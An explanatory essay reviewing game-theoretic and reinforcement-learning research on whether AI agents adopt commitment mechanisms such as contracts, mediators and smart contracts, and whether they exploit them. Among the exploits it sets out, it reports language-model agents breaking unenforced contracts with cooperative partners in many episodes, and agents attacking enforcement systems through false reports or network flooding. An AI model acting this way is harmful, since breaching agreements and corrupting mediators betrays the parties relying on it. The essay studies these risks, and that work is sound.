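# Would AI agents learn to use commitment mechanisms, and would they exploit them?

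## What is a commitment mechanism, and what counts as exploiting one?

A commitment mechanism is an arrangement by which an agent binds its future actions or payments so that others can rely on it. Examples include legal contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Game theorists and economists study these arrangements because, without them, many deals fall through when neither side can count on the other to keep its word, even though both would gain if both did.

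AI agents (programs that plan and take actions, such as placing orders, with little supervision) face the same problem. Would agents that learn adopt commitment mechanisms in order to cooperate, and would they also find ways to profit from the mechanisms' flaws? The two are probably related, since an agent that can work out why a contract is worth signing already understands part of what it needs to find the contract's weaknesses. This is only a guess, because researchers have mostly studied adoption and exploitation separately.

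The question has become practical. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Mastercard's head of product sees the sudden arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse as a turning point for "agentic commerce". The sums are still small. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) gives a forecast that agents will handle the whole purchase for $1.44 billion of US online retail sales this year. It also cites a survey in which 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent buy something unless they reviewed the purchase first. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, which crudely limits what the agent can commit them to.

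Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that an agent with access to someone's bank account should not hand over money just because the other side asks politely. It should cooperate when its owner benefits too. But in many deals one side pays first and collects later, and the other side could default in the meantime. People often manage this risk through reputation. An AI agent that somebody can start and delete at will may have no lasting reputation to lose, so its promises may be worth little unless something outside the agent backs them.

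### The prisoner's dilemma, before and after a contract

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all would be better off if they all cooperated. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a version in which the best possible score is 0. Its remedy is a contract under which a player who defects transfers 1.5 points to the other.

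| Choices of players A and B | Scores without the contract (A, B) | Scores with the contract (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, A does better by defecting, whatever B does. A gets 0 instead of −1 if B cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets −2, when mutual cooperation would have given each −1. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from −1 to 0 by defecting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) observes that talking doesn't help, because the players already have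 all the information there is and each prefers to defect whatever the other promises.

Under the contract, nobody pays when both cooperate, and the scores stay at −1. When only A defects, A's score falls from 0 to −1.5 and B's rises from −3 to −1.5. When both defect, the two payments cancel and each player still has −2. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting; if B defects, A gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting.

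Any payment *t* greater than 1, not just 1.5, makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, a player scores −1 by cooperating and −*t* by defecting. Against a defector, the scores are −3 + *t* and −2. The contract itself adds no value, since the scores in each row sum to the same total with or without it. If both players respond sensibly, they cooperate and neither pays the other.

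The surplus is the total gain from cooperating compared with having no agreement. Here the combined score rises from −4 to −2, so the surplus is 2, and this contract splits it evenly.

So far we have assumed that both players have signed the contract, but signing is also a choice. Suppose A proposes the contract, B accepts or refuses, and then they play. If B refuses, they are back in the original dilemma and get −2 each; if B accepts, they get −1 each. B might threaten to refuse unless A also pays a bribe, but if A ignores the threat, B would lose a point by carrying it out. Game theorists rule out such empty threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, one that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game. Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents to test whether they learn to sign in practice.

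### Ways of binding an agent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. The commitment is credible when others believe the agent will follow through. Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish "hard" devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which change what the options are worth.

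They also distinguish unconditional commitments from conditional ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who commits to cooperating unconditionally gives the other a reason to defect, since defecting then yields 0 instead of −1. If the player can instead commit to cooperating only if the other does, the other gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives an example from outside AI of an unconditional commitment going wrong, the restaurant chain Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which some have blamed for the chain's bankruptcy.

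A payment contract, such as the 1.5 contract, transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, but leaves them free to choose their actions. Payment contracts require something that the agents can transfer and that both value, which is not always available. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of cooperation mechanisms for language models, gives the example of an object with sentimental value, which is worth less to whoever receives it than to its owner.

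An action contract obliges an agent to take a particular action. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would bind both players to cooperate. Nobody has to calculate a penalty, but someone or something must be able to compel the action or block the alternatives.

A mediator is a third party that acts by a rule announced in advance, and agents may delegate their choice to it. One rule that works here is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then scores the same as by defecting, or a point more if the other player also delegates. Tewolde and colleagues compare mediators to navigation systems, which can route the drivers who follow them as a group.

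In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. A player might submit one that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, but if one submits anything else, the other's program defects. The commitment is binding because the program the others read is the one that runs, and outside a mathematical model somebody has to guarantee this.

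A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. In the basic use described in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), one agent writes a program that will transfer a sum to another under stated conditions and puts it on the blockchain, where the other agent can check it. This is more a way of carrying out a payment contract than an alternative to one. According to the paper, the main limit is that many agreements depend on facts about the physical world, such as the state of a building, and for these the program is useless without a reliable digital source of those facts.

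An agreement is binding if the enforcement system acts regardless of what the parties want when the commitment comes due. The enforcement system is whatever carries out the commitment, such as a court, a mediator, a blockchain and its operators, or a "judge" model (a language model that interprets the terms). Wyse and colleagues put both binding and non-binding agreements into a board game in which two players need each other's coloured chips to cross the board. In the non-binding version, a player promises to supply the chips for some of its partner's later moves but can fail to do so when the time comes. In one binding version, software transfers the chip automatically, and a player who has run out of promised chips scores zero. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language and a judge model reads the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covers the move,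 so how well the agreement binds depends on how accurately the judge interprets it.

### Three meanings of "learn"

People use "learn" for at least three processes here, and evidence about one carries over to the others only loosely.

Reinforcement learning agents, including those of Christoffersen and colleagues, learn by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An agent trained this way can end up using a contract without any idea of what contracts are for. It can also learn to exploit a loophole without understanding it, but only if the behaviour turns up during training and leads to more reward.

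A language-model agent reasoning from a prompt typically reads the mechanism's rules in its instructions and works out what to do on the spot, without any change to the underlying model. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models this way, telling each to maximise its own points. Success shows that a model can use a mechanism the first time it encounters one, though perhaps not that it worked everything out from scratch. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect this might be because the game is simple or appears often in training text.

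Selection needs no individual agent to change at all. If users drop agents that earn little and switch to agents that earn more, the population shifts. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. In a common form, an agent type with share $x_i$ of the population and payoff $f_i$ has the next-period share

$$x_i' = x_i \cdot \frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

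where $\bar f$ is the average payoff and all payoffs are positive. Types that beat the average grow and the rest shrink. Because payoffs depend on who else is around, the ranking can turn over. In a public-goods game with contracts, a small Qwen model came second among the six when all were equally common and second-worst after 1,000 rounds of selection, once its easier opponents had dwindled. If some exploit pays well, selection should spread the agents that use it even though none of them learned anything in the ordinary sense.

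### Four kinds of exploit

Exploiting a commitment mechanism means profiting from it in a way that defeats its intended purpose. The term is used for four kinds of behaviour: taking nearly all the surplus through valid terms, breaking an agreement, following an agreement's wording but not its purpose, and attacking the enforcement system.

In the example above, A could take nearly all the surplus by keeping the 1.5 penalty and adding a flat fee of 0.99 that B must pay A on signing. Both still cooperate, and A ends with −0.01 and B with −1.99. B signs because refusing would leave it with −2, which is 0.01 worse. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) lists outcomes like this among the security problems of cooperative AI.

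It is disputable whether this is an exploit. A bargained hard but broke no rule and told no lie, B could have refused, and their combined score is −2, the same as under the even split. The contract got the players out of the dilemma but did not leave both of them noticeably better off, so whether it succeeded depends on which of these was its purpose. Christoffersen and colleagues regard an outcome in which only the proposer gains as unfair in some settings and harmless in others, which seems right. Threats are a harder case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware works better when the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. The hacker may honour that commitment, but the victim, unlike B, is still worse off than if the other party had never appeared.

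Breaking an agreement is easier to recognise, as when a supplier takes the advance payment and delivers nothing. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated and then performed a catering contract that nothing enforced, and they broke it against cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. What counts as a breach depends on the form of the contract. Under the 1.5 contract, a player who defects and pays has not breached it, because it charges for defection but doesn't forbid it. Automatic enforcement can make some breaches impossible, and an agent seeking an advantage then has to find it in the contract's wording or in the enforcement itself.

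An agent can meet the letter of an agreement but not its purpose. For example, a caterer who owes forty meals by Friday might deliver forty meals that will spoil on Saturday. Contracts leave room for this because they are incomplete, meaning they rarely settle every detail of what each party must do. But an honest contractor also chooses the most profitable way to comply. The "Rational Complier", which Sajja and colleagues use as their model of a cooperative party, does as well for itself as it can within the terms. Distinguishing the caterer with the Friday meals from an efficient one therefore requires some evidence of what the parties meant, as well as a check on compliance.

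One way to exploit a commitment mechanism is to attack the system that enforces an agreement rather than the agreement itself. On a blockchain, for instance, the operator who orders the transactions in a block can see a large purchase coming, buy first, and sell to the purchaser at a higher price. Sun and colleagues use such cases to argue that researchers in cooperative AI too readily assume that mediators are trustworthy. Agents without an operator's powers can also exploit the system, for example by giving a mediator false reports.

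An agent can also use one attack to carry out another. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to be the party that sets the terms, and suggest that one might flood the communication network so that the mediator never receives the other agents' commitments. The resulting contract could appear valid and still be as lopsided as the one with the 0.99 fee.

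## When should self-interested agents want to commit?

A selfish player gains by signing the 1.5 contract in the prisoner's dilemma above, so we would expect rational agents to sign it. Game theorists have proved much more general results of this kind. Most show only that cooperation is *an* equilibrium once the mechanism is available, which is weaker than predicting that agents will cooperate.

The examples below mostly use the version of the prisoner's dilemma from Tewolde and colleagues' experiments. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is again worth one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

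### How much can conditional commitments achieve?

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes a divorcing couple whose dispute is a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can act alone or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has hired a flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets a payoff of 2. A spouse who then switches to a tough lawyer, or to acting alone, faces an aggressive opponent and gets at most 1. Both hiring flexible lawyers is therefore an equilibrium, even though the couple play only once and neither cares about the other.

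The lawyers are commitment devices, and they work because each responds to the *type* of lawyer on the other side rather than to what that lawyer does. Devices that respond to each other's final actions can contradict one another. For example, if two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

To state the general result, take a game between two players, where $S$ is the finite set of possible pairs of actions and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. Each player picks a device from a set $D_i$, and a response function $R: D_1 \times D_2 \to S$ gives the pair of actions that follows when two devices meet. The set of devices is "voluntary" if it also lets each player opt out and simply choose an action, as in the original game. The other side's device can then react to the opting out, but not to the action chosen.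 Finally, let

$$v_i = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$$

where $\sigma_i$ is player $i$'s strategy, possibly a random one, and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the other player's. This is what player $i$ gets when the other player does everything possible to hold $i$'s payoff down and $i$ makes the best of it. In the prisoner's dilemma the worst the other player can do is defect, so $v_i = 1$.

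The commitment folk theorem is then as follows. For every finite two-player game there is a single voluntary set of devices such that, for any probability distribution $\gamma$ over $S$ with

$$u_1(\gamma) \ge v_1 \quad \text{and} \quad u_2(\gamma) \ge v_2,$$

some equilibrium of the game of choosing devices gives the players exactly the expected payoffs $u_1(\gamma)$ and $u_2(\gamma)$. In words, the players can reach any outcome, or any lottery over outcomes, that gives each of them at least as much as the other could hold them down to. ("Folk theorem" is the usual name for similar results about repeated games, which many game theorists knew before anyone published them.)

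The proof constructs the devices. Each player submits a joint plan (the lottery $\gamma$), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the lottery. As long as one player picks a number at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. If the plans differ, or a player opts out, both players' fallback actions take effect. In equilibrium, each player chooses a fallback that holds the other down to $v_i$, so neither gains by submitting a different plan.

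In some games, players need the lottery. In one of the paper's examples, a player who fights while the other gives way gets 10, and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. No single outcome gives both players more than 2, but tossing a coin to decide who gives way gives each an average of 5.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs that the theorem allows fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). The theorem therefore allows both mutual cooperation, at (2, 2), and mutual defection, at (1, 1). At (2.5, 1), the players toss a coin between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which A defects while B cooperates, and B gets no more on average than under mutual defection. The theorem shows that commitment devices make cooperation possible for selfish players, but not that they make it likely.

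Kalai and colleagues sketch an extension to more than two players, provided the players can coordinate to punish whoever deviates. A more restrictive condition is that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* observes that earlier work on commitment between programs that can read each other had neglected private information, and proves a folk theorem for devices that can reveal such information conditionally. Even ordinary devices can sometimes transmit it. In another example from the 2010 paper, a treasure lies at A's home, at B's home or at a third place, and it takes two to dig. Each player knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. Without communication, they can meet at the treasure at most two times in three. With devices, a player who has the treasure at home picks a device that always stays there. A player who doesn't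 have it picks a device that goes to the other player's home if the other's device always stays there, and to the third place otherwise. They then always find the treasure.

### A mediator that makes delegation safe

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies mediators, which are devices that the players share. In the definition set out in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), a mediator has a set of messages that each player may send it and, for every possible group $C$ of players who do so, a strategy $\mathbf{c}_C$ that it plays on the group's behalf. Players who send nothing act for themselves. In the simplest case, the only message is "act for me". If the mediator's strategies make it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium. A mediator with this single message can implement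 any mediated equilibrium, so richer messages add nothing here.

The rule from the previous section (cooperate for both players if both delegate, defect for a player who delegates alone) gives each player three options in the prisoner's dilemma.

| A's choice | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

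If B cooperates, the mediator defects for A, so delegating gives A 3 points, the same as defecting, while cooperating gives 2. If B defects, A gets 1 by delegating or defecting and 0 by cooperating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So delegating is never worse for A than acting alone, and it is better when B delegates. The same is true for B because the game is symmetric.

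The mediator's move for a lone delegator is crucial, even though nobody delegates alone in equilibrium. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, A could get 3 by defecting while B delegated, and delegating would be no safer than cooperating without the mediator.

Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, uses the same rule to illustrate a stricter standard, the *strong* mediated equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing strategy together. Mutual delegation meets this standard because no outcome gives both players more than 2. The standard is harder to meet with many players. In a symmetric game, where all players have the same options and payoffs, there is always a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff if only single players can deviate. To guarantee one that also withstands groups of up to $k$ players, the number of players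 must be divisible by $k!$ (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$). Tennenholtz's example is Israel's parliament, which has 120 members, or 5!, so in any symmetric game among them a mediator could secure the maximum total against groups of up to five. With 121 players, the guarantee would not cover even pairs, because 121 is not divisible by 2.

AI agents with different owners and tasks will seldom be in symmetric positions, so these guarantees may not apply to them. More basically, the mediator must be reliable. It cannot force any agent to delegate, but once an agent has delegated, it must do what it announced.

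### Contracts that leave only efficient equilibria

Neither of these results rules out bad equilibria. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the conference version of the paper behind the 1.5 contract, claims a stronger result that rules them out.

Their game has many steps, and every agent sees the full state. Before the game starts, one designated agent proposes a contract, which any agent can veto. The contract specifies payments between the agents for every state and every combination of actions, plus a payment on signing, and the payments always sum to zero. Rewards at each step lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is now a discount factor below 1. By Theorem 3.1, if the proposer can choose any contract with payments of up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, then *every* subgame-perfect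 equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward.

The argument rests on the proposer's greed. Let $W^*$ be the highest total reward that the agents could achieve, and let $V_j^0$ be what agent $j$ gets if there is no contract. Nobody will sign for less than that, so the most that proposer $i$ can hope for is

$$W^* - \sum_{j \ne i} V_j^0.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer gets 4 − 1 = 3, which is the total payoff minus the other player's minimum. A contract with a lower total would leave less for the proposer after the others received their minimum, so the proposer has a purely selfish reason to want the total to be as large as possible.

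The proposer can reach this limit with a forcing contract, which specifies the best joint plan and sets a fine large enough to make departing from it unprofitable. The signing payment then transfers the others' gains to the proposer. In the prisoner's dilemma, any fine above 1 paid to the other player secures cooperation, and a signing fee of 1 leaves the proposer with 3 and the other player with 1. For the general case, the paper sets the fine at $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the most an agent could earn in the whole game. If rewards can be negative, an agent might gain up to twice that by departing, so the contract may need a larger fine or an added reward for compliance.

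At a fee of exactly 1, the other player gains nothing by signing, but in equilibrium it still accepts. If it refused, the proposer could charge slightly less than 1, which would make signing strictly better than refusing. But whatever fee below 1 the proposer chose, it could do better with one closer to 1, such as 0.999 instead of 0.99. It would then have no optimal offer, whereas in an equilibrium every agent plays an optimal strategy. The proposer therefore charges 1 and takes the whole surplus, leaving the other player exactly as well off as it would have been without a contract.

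The range of allowed contracts matters, because if fines were capped at 0.5, a lone defector would still get 2.5, more than the 2 from cooperating. But a contract that specifies a payment for every combination of actions can be enormous. With eight agents and five actions each, there are 390,625 combinations in every state. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract can base payments on just the current state and the next one, ignoring actions, if the best joint plan has "detectable deviations". This means that, from any state, when a single agent departs from the plan, the next state is always one that could not have followed if everyone had kept to the plan or if a different agent had departed alone. Anyone who sees the next state can then tell whether an agent departed and which one it was.

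The condition fails in many ordinary cases of teamwork. If two robots are supposed to push a cart together and the cart does not move, its position does not show which robot failed to push. A contract based on results alone would have to fine both or neither. The main part of the theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the contract can observe every action directly, which is a strong assumption outside a simulation.

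Having a single proposer is also essential. In one of the paper's counterexamples, two agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs (−1 each for mutual cooperation, −3 and 0 when only one defects). Agent 1 may propose contracts only while play stays at the outcome in which it cooperates and agent 2 defects. Once play leaves that outcome, the right to propose passes to agent 2. Agent 1 prefers a large share of a poor total to letting agent 2 make the next offer, so it proposes a contract that keeps them at this outcome and pays agent 1 a bonus for signing. They end up with a total of −3 per round when they could have had −2.

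### Cooperation as one equilibrium among several

Tewolde and colleagues prove a more modest theorem that covers more mechanisms. Suppose a game has an equilibrium $s^*$ and a combination of actions $a$ that every player strictly prefers to it. The players can then achieve the payoffs from $a$ in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they can use contracts or a mediator (Theorem 1). The same holds if they play repeatedly with a high enough chance of another round, or meet changing partners whose detailed histories they can see. In each case the players follow $a$ until somebody deviates, and then switch to $s^*$.

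In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let $\delta$ be the chance of another round. Permanent cooperation is worth $2/(1-\delta)$, while defecting now and facing mutual defection in every later round is worth $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good if $\delta$ is high enough, which here means $\delta \ge 1/2$. Contracts and mediators don't require future rounds, which matters for agents that can be deleted after a single deal.

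The theorem does not rule out universal defection. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium for everyone to defect throughout and reject any contract. This seems to conflict with Theorem 3.1, which also covers contracts, and with the earlier argument that refusing a good contract is an empty threat.

This happens because of how agents sign. If A proposes and B alone decides, B loses a point by refusing, so B should accept. But if a contract takes effect only when several agents accept it at the same time, and each expects another to refuse, no agent can change anything by accepting. Each loses nothing by refusing, so the threat to refuse is credible. The formal game in *Get It in Writing* also has all agents vote at once. The proof that they accept an offer slightly better than no contract works only if each votes as though its own vote were decisive.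 Without this assumption, refusing everything and then defecting is subgame perfect there too.

The assumption is mild because voting for a contract that would benefit you can't hurt you, and it helps if the others vote for it too. The same is true of delegating to the mediator. An agent that avoids any option that is sometimes worse and never better than another would therefore accept either mechanism. Universal defection remains possible only because agents that are certain the others will refuse have no reason to prefer accepting over refusing.

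### Why agents may not learn the equilibrium

No agent wants to leave an equilibrium, but that doesn't explain how agents would reach one. Tennenholtz points out that an agent has reason to play its part only if it assumes that all the others are committed to theirs, an assumption he considers unreasonably strong.

When everyone else defects, an agent learning to use the mediator gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects, so trial and error gives it no reason to prefer either. If the other player delegates with probability $q$ and otherwise defects, delegating earns $1 + q$ on average and defecting earns 1. The incentive to delegate is therefore only $q$, the probability that the other player delegates.

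Selection has the same trouble getting started. Under the replicator dynamics of the previous section, a population of delegators and defectors in which a share $q$ delegates has the next-period share

$$q' = q \cdot \frac{1+q}{1+q^2}.$$

Delegators who start at 1% of the population need a little over 100 rounds to become half of it. If they start at 0.1% they need about 1,000 rounds, and if there are none at the start, they never appear. If the mediator charges 0.05 points, delegating earns more than not delegating only when more than 5% of the others delegate. Below that share, selection drives delegators out, even though two delegators would still earn 1.95 each instead of 1.

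Learning agents may also gain nothing from signing a contract at first. The 1.5 contract adds no points to the game, so two untrained agents that choose their actions at random average 1.5 points each with or without it. Signing becomes attractive only once the agents behave differently with the contract than without it. For example, agents that have learnt to defect without a contract get 1 point each, so even random play under the contract is an improvement. Subgame perfection assumes that agents have already worked out how play would go under every contract anyone might propose, but a learning agent has experience only of the contracts it has tried.

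Even agents that all want to cooperate must settle on the same arrangement. Kalai and colleagues describe a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Many of the contracts would be equilibria, but two people choosing without talking would probably pick different ones. Kalai and colleagues expect that non-binding conversation would usually solve this. Talk is useful here, unlike in the bare prisoner's dilemma, because both sides want to choose the same contract. Language-model agents can hold such a conversation, but simple reinforcement learning agents usually have no channel for it.

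The theorems also assume that someone has found a good mediator rule or contract. When Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside the agents and rewarded it only for raising the total payoff, the agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because the mediator's objective didn't match theirs or because they did better by exploiting agents that had delegated. The researchers had to add constraints to the mediator's training so that delegating was in each agent's interest.

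## Do reinforcement learning agents learn to sign contracts?

Reinforcement learning agents have learned to sign contracts in several small games, but seldom without help. Researchers have forced agents to sign some of the time, imposed contracts on them for part of their training, or changed a mediator's incentives until each agent benefited from delegating to it. Most of this help addresses the problem described at the end of the previous section, that untrained agents gain nothing by signing.

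### Why agents first learned to refuse

The earliest of these experiments are in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020). One of its games, Gifting, has three players who each start with some chips. A player can throw a chip away or give it to another player, who keeps it. When the players have used up their own chips, the player who has received the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it.

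Suppose each player has one chip and player C throws its chip away. A and B then win the following amounts, and C gets whatever is left of the prize.

| | B gives its chip to A | B throws its chip away |
|---|---|---|
| A gives its chip to B | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| A throws its chip away | 1, 0 | ⅓, ⅓ |

A and B each do better by throwing their own chip away, whatever the other does, so two players who would like to form an alliance face a prisoner's dilemma. Agents that learned separately, without contracts, failed to form alliances. An alliance would raise A's and B's combined winnings from ⅔ to 1, but the extra ⅓ comes from C, so signing a contract benefits the signatories and not the whole group.

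Hughes and colleagues then added action contracts. An agent could name a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents' offers matched, the environment blocked their other actions, so both had to keep their promises. With these contracts, the agents learned to form alliances. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) warn that contracts over joint actions can take a lot of work to specify, because an agent has to know which contract it would enter for every combination of actions in every state. This is less of a problem in Gifting, where a player has only a few possible moves.

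In a second version, an agent could break its contract but was punished for doing so. The agents first learned that signing is bad. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it breaks most of the contracts it signs. If it has three possible moves and loses 1 point for any move other than the one it promised, it loses 0.67 points on average each time it signs. It can avoid the loss by learning to refuse to sign, which is a single choice, or by learning to keep its contracts, which means matching its move to whatever it promised. Refusing is easier, so the agent probably learns that first. But once it stops signing, it gets no more practice at keeping contracts, so it can't discover that it would benefit from signing contracts and keeping them.

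The researchers got around this by sometimes forcing the agents to sign. An agent that cannot refuse can avoid the punishment only by doing what the contract requires. As the agents learned to do this, signing stopped harming them and began to bring the benefits of an alliance, so they learned to use contracts. The experiment shows that agents can learn the value of signing once they are made to experience it, but not that they would learn it on their own. In the punishment version, they did not learn it without being forced to sign.

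### Contracts with one number left to choose

The experiments in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* use payment contracts. As in the game behind the theorem above, one agent proposes a contract, any other agent can veto it, and then they all play. The researchers fixed what would trigger a payment in each game, so the proposer chose only the size of the payment.

The experiments used five games, with groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents. Two were single-move games: the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, in which each agent decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. The other three took many steps and simulated traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

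The pollution game, Cleanup, has an orchard and a river. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough. Agents get reward for picking apples but none for removing waste, so each would rather pick apples while another agent cleans. For each piece of waste an agent removes, the contract transfers reward to it from all the other agents.

Some invented numbers show how such a contract works. Suppose four agents play, and removing a piece of waste costs the cleaner the time to pick one apple. It also makes two more apples grow, which the four agents share equally. The cleaner gives up 1 apple and gets back 0.5, so it won't clean, although the group would gain an apple overall. Let the contract pay the cleaner $t$ apples, at a cost of $t/3$ to each of the others. The cleaner's gain is

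$$-1 + 0.5 + t,$$

which is positive if $t > 0.5$. Each of the others gains $0.5 - t/3$, which is positive if $t < 1.5$. Any payment between 0.5 and 1.5 therefore makes everyone better off. If the payment is too low, nobody cleans, and if it is too high, the agents who would have to pay should reject it. The agents must find this range by trial and error.

The shared-resource game, Harvest, has the opposite problem. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents have picked bare doesn't recover. An agent that leaves the last few apples for later risks losing them to another agent. The contract fines an agent for picking apples where few others are left and gives the fine to the other agents.

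Christoffersen and colleagues compared the contracting agents with selfish agents that had no contracts, and with agents that could reward each other during play but could not commit to doing so in advance. They also trained a single controller that chose every agent's actions to maximise the total reward. Because this controller has no conflicts of interest, its results indicate how much the group could achieve if every agent cooperated. They ran each experiment five times. Reinforcement learning results often vary a lot between runs, so five runs are enough to detect a large, consistent difference but leave small ones uncertain.

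In the simpler games, agents given ordinary training simultaneously learned to propose contracts, accept them and play the game, and the contracts raised their total reward. Ordinary training was not enough in Cleanup with more agents.

One reason is that an untrained group cleans no more under a good contract than without one. An agent that would have to pay for cleaning might learn to reject the contract before any agent has learned to respond to it. Cleaning also benefits the group only later, after more apples have grown and agents have picked them, so an agent may take a long time to connect the contract with the extra apples.

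Larger groups make this worse because everyone must accept. If each agent other than the proposer accepts at random half the time, a contract takes effect in one in 2 episodes with two agents, one in 8 with four and one in 128 with eight. The agents then have very little opportunity to learn what the contract is good for. The alliance experiments had the same problem, but there the agents had learned to refuse, while here random refusals alone can block most contracts.

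The researchers' solution is a training procedure called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, the agents must accept a contract with a randomly chosen payment. They can see how large the payment is, and they learn how to play under payments of every size. In the second phase, the agents keep their way of playing fixed and learn only which contracts to propose and accept. The name refers to multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act well under many different objectives. Here, each contract gives the agents a different objective.

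In the first phase, the agents learn what subgame perfection assumes they already know. In ordinary training, they have to learn this while also deciding which contracts to sign, and if they get into the habit of refusing early on, they miss the experience they need.

MOCA did better than ordinary training in the larger Cleanup games, but in the public-goods game it earned less total reward than the single controller. Contracts also didn't help in Harvest with two agents, plausibly because two agents pick apples too slowly to exhaust them, leaving little conflict for a contract to resolve. The Harvest result shows that having a contract available doesn't always raise total reward, but if this explanation is right, it isn't evidence against contracts.

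Agents trained with MOCA choose whether to sign a contract, so adoption is voluntary in that sense. But they get this choice only after a first phase of training in which they must act under every kind of contract on offer. A company could train its own agents this way in simulation, but agents that encounter a new type of contract in the middle of a deal would not have had this preparation.

### Learning to delegate to a mediator

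An agent that uses a mediator doesn't need to learn how to keep its commitments, because the mediator acts for it. Ivanov and colleagues gave each agent one extra action, handing control to the mediator. Every agent had its own neural networks and learned only from its own rewards. Shared networks are common in this field, but the researchers avoided them because agents that share a network might cooperate simply because they are the same. The mediator also learned, and its reward was the total reward of the agents that had delegated to it.

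In a prisoner's dilemma, this worked without any extra help, and the two agents delegated 96% and 97% of the time. When both delegated, the mediator cooperated for them with 98% probability, but it almost never cooperated for an agent that delegated alone. Nobody had programmed this rule, which makes delegation safe; the mediator learned it. An untrained agent that picks at random from three actions delegates about a third of the time, which is often enough for the other agent to learn that delegating is beneficial.

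With three agents, a new problem arose because one agent could do better by not delegating to the mediator. In the paper's public-goods game, each agent either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the contributions are doubled and divided equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two contribute, each of them receives 4/3 for the unit they gave up, a gain of 1/3, while the third gains 4/3. A mediator that maximizes only the total reward of the agents that delegate to it will contribute for any two that do. The third agent therefore does better by staying out, and the other two still do better by delegating, since they would otherwise gain 0.

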